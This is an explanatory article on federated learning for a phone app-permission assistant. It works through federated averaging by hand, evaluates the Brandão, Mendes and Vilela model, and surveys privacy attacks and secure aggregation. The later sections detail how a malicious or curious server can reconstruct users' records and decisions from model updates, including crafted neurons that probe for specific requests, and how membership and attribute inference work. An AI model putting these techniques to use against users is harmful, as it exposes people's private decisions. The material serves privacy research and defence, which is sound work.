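One round of training can be followed by hand if the model has a single weight, $w$. This weight is the estimated chance that a user lets a game read the phone's location, and the assistant allows the request if $w$ is above 0.5. If the error is half the squared difference between $w$ and each answer (1 for allow, 0 for deny), averaged over a user's answers, the gradient is $w$ minus the share of requests the user allowed. Two users, Ana and Ben, take part, and the learning rate is 0.5.

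| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on the phone | 30 | 10 |
| Share allowed | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weight received from the server | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 |
| Weight returned | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 |

Ana holds three quarters of the decisions, so the new shared weight is

$$0.75 \times 0.35 + 0.25 \times 0.70 = 0.4375$$

Further rounds bring the weight closer to 0.375, the share of all 40 decisions that were "allow". A server that collected the decisions would reach the same number.

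If Ana and Ben each take two training steps before replying, the average after one round is about 0.406, which would otherwise take two rounds. McMahan and colleagues use extra steps to reduce the number of rounds because phones have computing power to spare but slow uploads, and usually take part only while charging and on Wi-Fi. In one of their experiments, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds with about 300 steps per round, compared with 626 rounds with a single step per round. In another, which used social media posts by more than 500,000 authors, extra steps cut the number of rounds needed to reach a set accuracy in predicting the next word from 820 to 35.

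Training a permission model this way would use little bandwidth. The network in the next study probably has on the order of 10,000 weights, so each upload would be around 40 kilobytes.

### A federated model for permission requests

Brandão, Mendes and Vilela (2022), in *Prediction of Mobile App Privacy Preferences with User Profiles via Federated Learning*, applied federated learning to the decisions of the same 93 volunteers whom Mendes and colleagues studied. The volunteers had allowed about 66% of the requests. The researchers used the recorded decisions and did not run the system on phones in daily use. Their design first groups users into privacy profiles, then trains a network that takes the profile as one of its inputs.

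They tried two ways of building the profiles without showing the server anyone's choices. One is hierarchical clustering, the method that Liu and colleagues had used centrally. It needs the distance between every two users, where each user is a list of average answers, one for each combination of app category and permission. For users with lists $X$ and $Y$, the distance is

$$\sqrt{X \cdot X + Y \cdot Y - 2\,X \cdot Y}$$

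Each phone can compute its own term, $X \cdot X$ or $Y \cdot Y$. Only the product $X \cdot Y$ involves both people, and a protocol can compute it while hiding the two lists with random numbers. Running this protocol for every pair is impractical for a large service. The 93 volunteers form 4,278 pairs, but a million users would form about 500 billion. Each phone also has to fill the gaps in its list from its own data, because it has no access to other people's answers.

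The other way uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups and represents each group by its centre. Here a point is one combination of app category and permission, together with the user's average answer. Each phone groups its own points and sends only the encrypted centres. The server combines the centres from all phones into shared profiles without reading any one phone's contribution. This requires far less communication and leaves no gaps to fill. It also lets a user belong to several profiles at once. The network receives the percentage of the user's points in each profile as inputs, for example 10%, 30% and 60%.

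The network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons and predicts "allow" or "deny". Its inputs are the profile, details of the request (such as the app's category and the permission) and details of the situation (such as the hour, the network connection and whether the app is visible). The researchers left out the user's location category and whether the user had expected the request, because a phone would have to ask the user for both. To keep the model from learning to allow every request, each phone repeated examples of its user's rarer answer until both answers were equally common. This cannot work for someone who has always given the same answer.

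Brandão and colleagues compared the clustering methods using three to ten profiles. In validation, which they used to choose among versions, the best privacy-preserving version was k-means with nine profiles, with an F1 score of 0.91. Hierarchical clustering with three profiles was the worst, at 0.87. On the 20% of the data held back for the final test, the chosen model reached an F1 score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.88.

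### How good is the result?

An F1 of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds, because an assistant that always answered "allow" would score about 0.80. Always allowing would also score well on the data of Liu and colleagues. Mendes and colleagues noticed this problem too and called the F1 score misleading. The researchers do not state which answer they count as positive, but it was almost certainly "allow", because if about 34% of the test requests were refusals and the model got 12% of all requests wrong, its F1 for "deny" could not have exceeded about 0.85. Accuracy is more informative here. The federated model was wrong 12% of the time, compared with about 34% for always allowing, so it made roughly two thirds fewer errors.

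Brandão and colleagues did not compare the model with Android's ask-once rule. According to Mendes and colleagues, in about 15% of cases that rule would have allowed a request that the volunteers refused. The federated model wrongly allowed or wrongly refused 12% of requests in total, so it probably allowed fewer unwanted requests, although the two figures come from different test sets.

The evidence that the system matches central training is also limited. The researchers found little difference between central and distributed clustering, but they trained the network federatedly in both cases. To compare the whole system with a central one, they cite the 90.02% reported by Liu and colleagues, who studied a different and more permissive group. A fairer reference is the central model that Mendes and colleagues trained on the same volunteers' decisions, which reached an F1 of about 0.88 without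 asking users what they expected. The federated model's 0.90 suggests that leaving the data on the phones reduces accuracy only slightly at this scale, but it doesn't prove that the federated model is better, because the two teams used different models and test procedures.

Brandão and colleagues also give a score of 0.744 "without profiles", which would mean that profiles add almost 16 points, but they describe no experiment that produced it. The number was probably miscopied from the 74.24% that Liu and colleagues reported without profiles, which Brandão and colleagues quote correctly earlier in their paper. Always allowing would also score higher than 0.744. On the same volunteers' data, the central model of Mendes and colleagues scored about 0.81 without profiles and 0.88 with them, so a gain of around 7 points is a better estimate.

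The most important limit is that every participant contributed to both the training and test data, so the result applies to people whose other decisions helped train the model. Each volunteer had answered about 700 requests on average, many of them probably repeat requests from the same app for the same permission. The researchers do not say how they divided the decisions. If they did so at random, the model could have been tested on near copies of requests in its training data. They also describe building the profiles before splitting the data, in which case each person's profile already reflected some of the answers the model was supposed to predict.

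The system would first have to match a new user to a profile. It might do this with the questions that Liu and colleagues asked new users, but nobody has tested them with the federated model. A better experiment would train the model on some of the volunteers, treat the rest as new users and measure accuracy after they had answered zero, five and twenty questions.

The model also did worse for people who refused most requests, partly because the F1 score tends to fall when the positive answer is rare. But these users are likely to care most about an assistant's mistakes, and an average over a mostly permissive group can hide poor results for them. The volunteers also skewed considerably towards young, technically skilled people. Vilela (2023) reports in *Prediction of User Privacy Preferences in Mobile Devices via Federated Learning* that 71% were aged 18 to 24 and 57% studied or worked in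 IT.

### What the server still receives

Brandão and colleagues describe their system as protecting users even from the server. That is fair for the clustering, where the server handles encrypted data, but too strong for the network training, where each phone sends its weights unencrypted in every round.

Weights can reveal the decisions used to train them. In the example above, the server sent Ana 0.5 and got back 0.35, so its operator can work out that she allows 20% of such requests. A real network's weights are harder to interpret, but the risk remains unless a protocol hides the individual updates or the phones add random noise to them.

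The phones also send the server their test scores. A developer could use these to notice that the model fails for certain people, but a score can also reveal something about the person. F1 cannot always be computed for someone who has given only one kind of answer, so the server could infer from a missing score that a user always allows or always refuses. A provider could collect only the average score across many phones, but then it could not tell which users the model works badly for.

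Users who are told "your data stays on your phone" would probably not expect any of this. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers explain exactly what a device will send before asking people about their privacy preferences. A privacy assistant should give the same explanation before asking users to join the training.

### Why one model does not suit everyone

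Ana and Ben get a shared weight of 0.375. This is below 0.5, so the assistant refuses every game that asks for location. It is right for 24 of Ana's 30 requests and for only one of Ben's 10. More training rounds would not help Ben, because 0.375 is already the best single weight for the combined data.

McMahan and colleagues tested a milder form of this problem. They sorted images of digits so that most simulated phones held only two of the ten digits. Training then took 229 rounds instead of 20, because each phone fitted the model to its own two digits before the server averaged the results. With some settings, taking several training steps per round was slower than taking one. But uneven data did not always slow training. A model trained on Shakespeare's plays learned faster with one speaking role per phone (41 rounds) than with the lines shuffled (192 rounds). They suspect that a few long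 roles made local training especially productive.

But in these experiments one model could in principle be right for everyone, since people agree on what a 7 looks like. With permission requests, two people can give opposite answers to the same request and both be right about what they want. A model that sees only the request will be wrong for one of them, however long it trains. In the data of Brandão and colleagues, location and contacts accounted for half of the requests, and the answers for both were often mixed. Some of this variation may come from individuals deciding differently in different situations, but the gain from profiles suggests that differences between people matter too.

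The weighted average may be unfair. It gives Ana three times as much influence as Ben only because she has answered three times as many requests. In a real service, the shared model would mostly reflect the decisions of people who use many apps or answer many prompts. The server could give every phone the same weight, but then a user with three hasty answers would count as much as one with 700 careful ones.

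### Adapting the shared model to each user

The simplest remedy is to give the model an input that describes the user, such as the profile in Brandão and colleagues' system or the user's past refusal rate, which worked well in the Berkeley studies. One shared model can then learn that games should get the location from people like Ben but not from people like Ana.

Another remedy is local fine-tuning, in which the phone downloads the finished shared model, trains it a little further on the user's own decisions and keeps the result. If Ben's phone takes one more step from 0.375, the weight becomes

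$$0.375 + 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.375) \approx 0.64$$

The assistant now allows games to read his location, and the server receives nothing from this last step. The fully local Berkeley assistant already worked much like this in its field test, starting from a model that the researchers had trained on collected decisions. Federated learning would change only where the starting model comes from. But a phone with very few decisions may adapt its model to a careless tap, so the model should stay close to the shared one until the phone has more decisions to learn from.

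A network can also keep some of its layers personal. Write the weights on phone $k$ as $(u^k, v^k)$. The phone trains both parts, but the server receives and averages only the shared part:

$$u \leftarrow \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, u^k, \qquad v^k \text{ stays on phone } k$$

In the permission network, phones could share the hidden layer while each keeps its own output layer. The hidden layer would learn which requests resemble each other, and the output layer, with only 101 numbers, would learn how the phone's user responds to them. The server would no longer receive the part that most directly expresses the user's preferences. The hidden layer would still contain some information about those preferences, because the phone trained it on the same decisions. A new user would need a default output layer, such as the typical one for a profile.

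Some systems instead train a separate model for each group of similar users, but the server may then learn which group each person belongs to. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *MingledPie* that even an honest-but-curious server can easily infer users' preferences from such groups, and they propose mixing the groups to make this harder. In a privacy assistant, the group would amount to the user's privacy profile, which the encrypted clustering of Brandão and colleagues was meant to hide.

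### Work from 2025 and 2026

Very little recent work applies federated learning to privacy preferences. For a related task, *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025) describes training a model on users' devices to predict which app they will select. The model has a shared part and adjustments for each user. A permission assistant could use the same approach, but predicting which app someone will select is different from predicting what they want to keep private.

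There seems to be no published study in which people's phones jointly fine-tune a language model on their privacy decisions, but federated fine-tuning has been done with other data. *GuidaPA* (2026) trains a chatbot for the Italian public administration over 15 federated rounds, using documents from two government platforms, and reports results close to those of central training. It uses QLoRA, which compresses a language model, freezes it and trains only a small set of added weights. For a frozen table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition can be the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so participants send about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training across two institutions with servers and stable documents is much easier than training across thousands of phones with a few dozen decisions each.

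In the closest recent study, *Personalized Image Privacy Advisors via Federated Daisy-Chaining*, Banerjee, Subramaniam and colleagues built an assistant that estimates how risky a particular user would consider sharing a photo. They used ratings from 442 people on a scale from −3 to 3 and simulated the federated training on a single machine. Half of the ratings came from 114 of these people.

The CFedDC method treats those 114 users as data-rich and the others as data-poor. The server groups the data-rich users by comparing the last layers of their models. A data-poor user's device tests each group's model on the user's own ratings and picks the group whose model performs best. It then receives the model of a randomly chosen member of that group and fine-tunes it. The table gives the average error in points on the rating scale.

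| Training method | Data-poor users | Data-rich users |
|---|---|---|
| Each user alone | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Federated averaging | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Passing models between users, without groups | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Passing models within groups (CFedDC) | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Plain federated averaging helped users with few ratings but barely helped those with many, who presumably had enough data to show that the average model did not suit them. Personalisation improved the results for both. Most of the gain came from passing models on and fine-tuning them, since the grouping made almost no difference for users with few ratings and slightly worsened the results for those with many.

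The methods that achieve this accuracy reduce privacy. Passing a model on gives one person's freshly trained weights to a stranger as well as to the server. The grouping requires the server to compare individual models, so it would not work with a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the models. Since the grouping added so little accuracy, a privacy assistant could leave it out and fine-tune an averaged model on each phone. Banerjee and colleagues did not report how much of the gain would remain.

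## What can an attacker learn from federated learning?

A server that receives model updates can sometimes recover the exact records a device trained on. In an experiment published in April 2026, a malicious server recovered and verified all 2,048 records of one participant. An honest-but-curious server mostly failed to reconstruct photos from modern image networks, but that result may not carry over to a permission model, which is smaller and simpler. Other participants see only the shared model, so they can usually only check a guess that a particular record was in the training data.

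### Why an update can contain a record

The leak begins in the network's first layer. Each neuron there multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. For a record $x$, the total is

$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron with a positive total is active. During training, the phone calculates how much the model's error would change if $z$ rose slightly. This number is the neuron's error signal, $c$, and it is zero for an inactive neuron. The gradients for the neuron's weights and bias are

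$$\nabla_w = c\,x, \qquad \nabla_b = c$$

If the server divides the first layer's weight gradients by the matching bias gradients, the error signal cancels and only the training record remains. A phone that sends new weights after a single training step reveals the same gradients, because the server knows the old weights and the learning rate.

Suppose a record has four yes-or-no inputs: whether the app is a game, whether it is a taxi app, whether it requests location, and whether it is visible on the screen. A game that requests location in the background gives $x = (1, 0, 1, 0)$. With an error signal of 0.2, the weight gradient is (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. An attacker who divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the exact record, (1, 0, 1, 0).

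Now suppose the phone also trains on a background request from a taxi app, $x = (0, 1, 1, 0)$, with an error signal of 0.1. The gradients of the two records add up, and the server can only compute

$$\frac{(0.2,\,0,\,0.2,\,0) + (0,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0)}{0.2 + 0.1} \approx (0.67,\; 0.33,\; 1,\; 0)$$

This is an average of the records, weighted by their error signals. The server can still tell that both requests were for location and that neither app was visible, because averaging doesn't change an input that is the same in every record. With only two records of yes-or-no inputs, it could even separate the remaining inputs, since the values 0.67 and 0.33 must come from different records. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with more records.

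The user's answer affects the error signal, although it is not one of the inputs. Once the server has the inputs, it can run its own copy of the model with "allow" and with "deny" and see which answer produces the signal it received. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered labels this way for image and sensor data, and every label was correct across eight datasets.

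### Searching for data that fit the update

Reconstructing training records from a model update is called gradient inversion. Division works only for certain networks and needs a neuron that responds to a single record. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general method, which searches for data that would have produced the same update.

1. The attacker starts with a guess, often random noise.
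2. The attacker computes the gradient that the guess would produce in the current model.
3. The attacker measures how far this gradient is from the one the phone sent.
4. The attacker changes the guess slightly to reduce the distance and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the goal as

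$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \left\lVert \nabla_w L(w, x') - g \right\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient from the phone, $L$ is the model's error, $w$ stands for all the model's weights, and $x'$ is the guess. The original demonstration used small, early image networks. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that this goal has hardly changed since. Later attackers have mostly added assumptions about what the data should look like, for example that neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to have similar colours.

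A guess can still be wrong even if its gradient closely matches the real one. Ana, the user in the earlier example who allowed 20% of her 30 requests, produced a gradient of 0.3, but so would anyone who allowed one request out of five. An attacker can look at a reconstructed photo and judge whether it is plausible, whereas a wrong row of numbers can look as plausible as the right one. This difficulty has made tabular data seem safer than it is.

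### A malicious server can separate the records

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that separates the training records combined in a participant's update and checks each result. The server alters the model's weights and biases before sending them out, and the participant's device trains the altered model as usual.

The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each record then has a single score, $w \cdot x$, and each neuron becomes active above its own threshold. With weights of (3, 1, 2, 0), the game's request scores 5 and the taxi app's request scores 3. A neuron with a threshold of 4 responds only to the game, while a neuron with a threshold of 2 responds to both. Subtracting the first neuron's gradients from the second's leaves only the taxi app:

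$$\frac{(0.2,\,0.1,\,0.3,\,0) - (0.2,\,0,\,0.2,\,0)}{0.3 - 0.2} = (0,\,1,\,1,\,0)$$

The subtraction works if a record has the same error signal at both neurons. The server ensures this by choosing later layers that pass signals back in fixed, known proportions, which it can correct for.

A real attacker does not know the scores in advance, so the server spreads its thresholds across the whole range, which divides the records into slices. If the difference between two neighbouring neurons is zero, the slice between them is empty. In the next round, the server divides only the remaining slices more finely.

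The server also changes the last layer at random between rounds to find out whether a slice holds one record or several. This changes every record's error signal. Suppose the game and the taxi app share a slice and their signals change from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.05. The old blend was (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0). If the new cut has separated them, the server receives (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.05, 0.05, 0), and can rebuild the old blend by adding two thirds of the first to twice the second. If they still share a slice, it receives only (0.3, 0.05, 0.35, 0), and no multiple of that equals the old blend. Diana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if the server can rebuild the old blend, then with probability 1 it has separated the records.

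One test of the attack used census records from California, on which a network was trained to predict people's incomes. One participant held 2,048 records and trained a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The attack recovered every record by round 11 and verified them all in round 12, with no false reconstructions. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with a hint about the data. After four rounds, it had found nearly 1,000 correct records, but also about 430 false ones that the attacker could not tell apart from the correct ones. The new attack also recovers the value the model was learning to predict, which in a permission assistant would be the user's decision.

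In this test, the device took one training step on all its data in each round. Federated averaging usually takes several steps, during which the weights change and the slices become less distinct. Diana and colleagues repeated the attack with 1,024 records, 30 rounds and several local steps per round. The table gives the average number of records the attack recovered correctly, followed by the number of false ones.

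| Passes over the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 / 18 | 803 / 47 | 804 / 182 |
| 2 | 419 / 20 | 647 / 57 | 863 / 116 |
| 3 | 324 / 29 | 521 / 68 | 761 / 136 |
| 5 | 259 / 27 | 403 / 68 | 547 / 138 |

The attack still recovered a quarter of the records after 40 training steps (five passes in batches of 128). However, the learning rate was very low (0.0001), so the weights changed less than they might in ordinary training. The attack also relies on precise subtraction. Neural networks usually train with numbers of 32 bits or fewer, but the researchers used 64 bits, and rounding errors still kept the attack from recovering a full set of phone motion data.

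The server also has to reach the same participant round after round. Phones in a large federated system may take part only once, which would stop the attack if the server chose them at random. But a malicious server can keep choosing the same phone whenever it is available.

*TIGER* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, notes that participants may be able to detect attacks by a malicious server if they can audit the model. For example, a layer of neurons with identical weights would be easy to spot. *No More Guessing*, by contrast, assumes that devices apply whatever model they receive. Ordinary users cannot check the model themselves, and the software on their phones usually comes from the company that runs the server.

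### Why photos have been harder to recover

Valadi and colleagues studied an honest-but-curious server that uses the search method, and they gave it nearly every advantage. In most of their tests, the participant trained on a single image for a single step, and the server already knew the label. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard configurations, the server could reconstruct a partly recognisable picture from only one, Swin-T. When the participant trained on two images instead of one, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise. The attack failed completely against three networks that detect objects in photos under normal training.

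A failed search may mean that the gradient lacks the information or that the attacker searched badly. To tell which, the researchers took small steps from random noise towards the true image and compared each one with ten random steps of the same size. For the three object detectors, at least one random step improved the fit to the gradient more than the step towards the true image in 88% to 97% of comparisons, so the search had almost no guidance towards the true image. For two of the classifiers, the step towards the true image was nearly always the best, yet the attack still failed, probably because many different images fit the gradient about equally well.

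Small details of a network affected whether the attack worked. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale values as they pass through. The attack tended to fail when these layers computed the scale from the current image, as they often do in training, but some of the same networks became vulnerable when the scale was fixed. Valadi and colleagues tested only one target per setting, so these are patterns, not proven causes. They also excluded attackers who have learned from other data what the images should look like, although such attackers have produced better reconstructions. They conclude that image reconstruction is improbable in modern configurations with an honest-but-curious server, but leave open whether this holds for other kinds of data.

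This conclusion is compatible with the recovery of all 2,048 census records. In the census experiment, the server could alter the model, and it calculated the records directly instead of searching for them. The census network's first layer also connected every neuron to every input, which makes the division work. Modern image networks instead apply the same small filters at many positions in a photo, so even one photo produces a blend of its own parts. The type of data matters less than it may seem, since Diana and colleagues also recovered a full set of small photos from a fully connected network.

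An honest-but-curious server can also recover training records if the model's first layer is fully connected. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, the server looks for neurons that respond to only one record. It recovers that record by division, calculates what the record contributed to all the other neurons, and subtracts it. Some neurons that had blended two records now contain only one, so the server can repeat the process. With the model unaltered, the attack recovered 94% to 100% of the photos in batches of up to 128, and all 64 records in a batch of phone motion data. On many of the datasets, a server that could adjust the biases recovered more than 90% of the records in batches of several hundred in a single round.

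These tests used one training step and a network of 1,000 neurons with random starting weights, as at the very beginning of training. They do not show how well the attack works later in training or after several local steps, but they do show that records can be exposed even when the server follows the protocol.

### What this means for a permission model

The network that Brandão and colleagues trained on permission decisions resembles the vulnerable networks more than the resistant ones, because it is small, with 100 hidden neurons, and takes tabular data. Its exposure can only be inferred, since there are no known attacks on it and the researchers do not state which activation function it uses.

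The user's privacy profile is probably the easiest thing to recover. Its percentages are the same in every record from that user, so they survive the blending, however many records there are. If $p$ is the profile, and $\Delta w_p$ and $\Delta b$ are the changes in a neuron's profile weights and bias, then

$$\frac{\Delta w_p}{\Delta b} = p$$

For example, if the profile is 10%, 30% and 60% and the bias falls by 0.02, the three profile weights fall by 0.002, 0.006 and 0.012. This holds at every training step, and so for the total after many steps, with any activation function. It requires that the neurons have biases and that the phones use plain gradient descent, as in standard federated averaging. An honest-but-curious server could then read the profile from one update, even though the encrypted clustering was meant to hide it.

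Individual decisions would be harder to recover. The subtraction method of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi can recover at most one record per neuron, so a passive server could recover at most 100 of an average volunteer's roughly 560 training decisions from one update. It would probably recover far fewer, because most neurons would respond to many records at once.

A malicious server could learn more if the network uses ReLU. If the network has a tenth as many neurons as the one in the census experiment, the server could examine about a tenth as many slices per round, so a full recovery might take a few dozen rounds with the same phone. The server would then have a log of which kinds of apps had requested what, at which hour and on what type of connection, along with the user's answers. Repeated requests would not hide the log's contents, because blending identical records produces the same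 record.

A malicious server may need only one round to learn one particular fact. It can design a neuron to respond to only one combination of yes-or-no inputs, with a weight of 1 for each "yes" in that combination and −1 for each "no". For the game's request, $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, the weights are $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. With a bias of −1.5, the total is 0.5 for this request and at most −0.5 for any other combination. If the user's data do not contain the request, the neuron is never active and its weights come back unchanged, however many training steps the phone takes. If the weights do change, the data contained the request, and the direction of the change would usually show whether the user allowed or refused it. The server can make the neuron ignore an input, such as the hour, by setting its weight to zero.

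With 100 neurons, the server could run 100 such tests at once. A provider might check whether a user has ever answered a request from a dating app or a health app, and how they answered. A smooth activation function such as the sigmoid would make this harder, because every record would then affect every neuron.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. This works because models usually fit their training records more closely than new ones. In the simplest attack, the attacker runs the record through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. Federated learning gives attackers more information, since the server receives each participant's model in every round and participants receive every new version of the shared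 model. An attacker can then track how the error on a record changes over time.

What a correct guess reveals depends on which model the attacker tests. If the server tests the model from Ana's phone, it learns that Ana made a particular decision. A fellow participant who tests the shared model learns only that someone made it. That reveals little if the decision is common, since thousands of people have let a weather app read their location. But a rare combination of app, permission and circumstances could point to one person, especially if the attacker already knows that person takes part.

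An attack's success rate is informative only alongside its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Both rates can vary widely, as three recent tests show.

*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers seven attacks on a system in which ten participants trained an image classifier. *Res-MIA* (2026) includes a simple error-threshold attack on a similar system. In a red-team exercise by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), four participants trained a model to predict soybean seed colour from genetic data, and the attacker was a malicious server working with one of them. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports the results of two attacks on one participant's model.

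The last column of the table shows the share of flagged records that are actually members, assuming an attacker tests 10,000 records, of which 100 are members.

| Unprotected system | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, similar data on all devices, best attack | 12.4% | 0.1% | 56% |
| Bai and colleagues, very different data on each device | 76% | 0.1% | 88% |
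| de Carvalho Bertoli, genetic data | 46% to 92% | at most 1% | 32% to 48% |
| *Res-MIA*, simple attack | 80% | 38% | 2% |

The simple attack finds more members than any other except the genetic test at its best, but 98% of the records it flags would not be members, so it would tell a provider almost nothing about an individual user. *Res-MIA* proposes a method that cuts the false-positive rate by nearly half, but the rate is still too high for this purpose. The best attack in the first row misses most members, but about half of the records it flags are members. A provider could use it to confirm a few of a user's decisions with some confidence, particularly if the provider had other reasons to suspect them. The weakest of the seven attacks found only 2.2% of members at the same false-positive rate as the best one.

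The genetic test probably overstates the risk for a permission model. Each record had 125,767 features, participants held few records, and the models trained for 100 passes over the data, so they largely memorised it. The rates also come from 13 members and 103 non-members, so one more correct guess about a member would raise the success rate by almost eight percentage points. By contrast, *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) reports that three attacks on an unprotected model reached an accuracy of at most 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

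The second row is the most worrying for a privacy assistant. Bai and colleagues found that the same attack became about six times as successful when participants' data differed more, and people's permission decisions differ considerably. But a shared model with about 10,000 weights has limited room to memorise tens of thousands of decisions, many of them nearly identical. A single phone's model is more likely to fit its data too closely, because it goes through many training steps on a few hundred decisions. The server therefore probably poses a greater membership risk than other users do, but nobody seems to have measured either risk on permission data.

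Participants can also interfere with the training to learn more. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which malicious participants test whether someone else has a particular record by training on it with the wrong label. This pushes the shared model towards the wrong answer. If another participant has the record with its correct label, their training counteracts the push, and the attackers can see that the model still answers correctly. The attackers also mix in updates from correctly labelled records so that the server does not discard their updates as outliers. The attack got past all the filters that Mo and colleagues tested.

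This attack would work less well against common permission requests. If attackers trained the model to refuse location access to weather apps, updates from thousands of users would reverse the change, and the attackers would learn only what most people do. The attack is a greater threat in a small group, such as the employees of one company, where one person's decisions may visibly affect the model.

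### Inferring a user's general traits

In attribute inference and property inference, an attacker tries to learn general facts about a person or their data, such as age, religion or how often the person refuses requests. A blend of all the person's records may be enough for this, without any individual record.

One attack resembles the search for records but is much easier because the server has to guess only one value. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) describes attacks in which the server knows a participant's public details and tries different values for a sensitive one. The server computes the update each value would produce and keeps the value whose update is closest in direction to the real one. More data on the device makes this harder. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, the attack's accuracy almost halved when the participant's genetic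 dataset grew from 50 to 1,000 records.

A malicious server can avoid this problem by isolating the participant. In every round, it returns the participant's own model instead of the shared one, so the model trains only on that phone's data. If the server does this to Ana, her weight moves from 0.5 to 0.35, then to 0.275 and 0.2375, and approaches 0.2, the exact share of requests she allows. In a larger network, the result is a detailed model of one person's decisions, which the provider could query about any request, including ones the person has never received.

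*RESFL* (2025) tests an attack that also works for an honest-but-curious server. The server summarises each update with simple statistics, such as how much each layer changed and which weights changed the most. It then trains a second model to predict a sensitive trait from these statistics, using separate data labelled with that trait. A provider of permission assistants could collect such data from volunteers who state their age or religion, then apply the second model to every other user's updates. Researchers have predicted such traits from the apps on a phone, so updates that depend on app categories may well carry some of the same information. It is unknown how much of that information remains in the updates when the assistant is trained on permission decisions.

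A user's overall attitude to privacy would be easier to infer. In a typical classifier, the output neuron's bias changes in proportion to the average gap between the model's predictions and the user's answers. If the shared model predicts that a user will allow 66% of requests and the user allows only 20%, the bias moves sharply towards "deny". Brandão and colleagues balance each user's answers before training, which incidentally reduces this leak, but someone who refuses every request would still stand out.

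## Can a server add up model updates without seeing any single one?

Secure aggregation lets a server add up model updates from phones without seeing any single one, because the protocol reveals only the sum. The protection is strong against an honest-but-curious server, but a malicious server can often bypass it by arranging for the sum to contain only one person's update.

The server needs only totals to compute a federated average. In the earlier example, Ana's weight changed by −0.15 after 30 decisions and Ben's by 0.20 after 10. Their phones could submit 30 × (−0.15) = −4.5 and 10 × 0.20 = 2, along with the counts 30 and 10. The totals are −2.5 and 40, so the shared weight changes by −2.5/40 = −0.0625, from 0.5 to 0.4375 as before.

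### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google, 2017) described the protocol that most later work builds on. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out in the total.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third user, Cleo, have updates of 5, 2 and 8. Ana and Ben share the mask 40, Ana and Cleo share 71, and Ben and Cleo share 15. The phones calculate modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99.

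| User | Update | Masks | Result | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | + 40 + 71 | 116 | 16 |
| Ben | 2 | − 40 + 15 | −23 | 77 |
| Cleo | 8 | − 71 − 15 | −78 | 22 |

The server adds 16, 77 and 22 to get 115, which wraps around to 15, the sum of the three updates. Any three updates with that total could have produced the numbers it received, so it can't learn anything else from them. In a real system, each phone scales and rounds its weight changes to whole numbers and masks each one separately. The modulus has to be large enough that the true total never wraps around.

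Phones cannot usually contact each other directly, so they have to agree on masks through the server without revealing them. They use Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Ana's phone picks a secret number $a$ and publishes $g^a$, and Ben's phone picks $b$ and publishes $g^b$, where $g$ is a public value. Each phone then raises the other's published value to the power of its own secret:

$$(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^{ab}$$

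The phones do this calculation in a mathematical group chosen so that, as far as anyone knows, the server cannot feasibly compute $g^{ab}$ from the two published values. They then use $g^{ab}$ to seed a pseudorandom generator, which produces one mask for each weight in the model.

### When a phone drops out

If Cleo's phone loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 16 + 77 = 93, which still contains the masks 71 and 15 that Cleo's number would have cancelled. The server could recompute these masks with Cleo's secret key, but her phone is offline and can't send it.

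The phones prepare for this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For example, a phone can split the secret 7 into three shares, any two of which are enough. It draws a line that starts at height 7, with a random slope of 30, and hands out the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 37, 67 and 97. Anyone with two of these can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. Someone with only one share learns nothing, because every possible secret fits some slope. (The real calculation is again modular, and higher thresholds use curves instead of lines.)

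Each phone splits its secret key among the others before it sends its update. When Cleo drops out, the remaining phones send the server their shares of her key. The server recomputes her masks and subtracts them, which gives 93 − 71 − 15 = 7, the sum for Ana and Ben.

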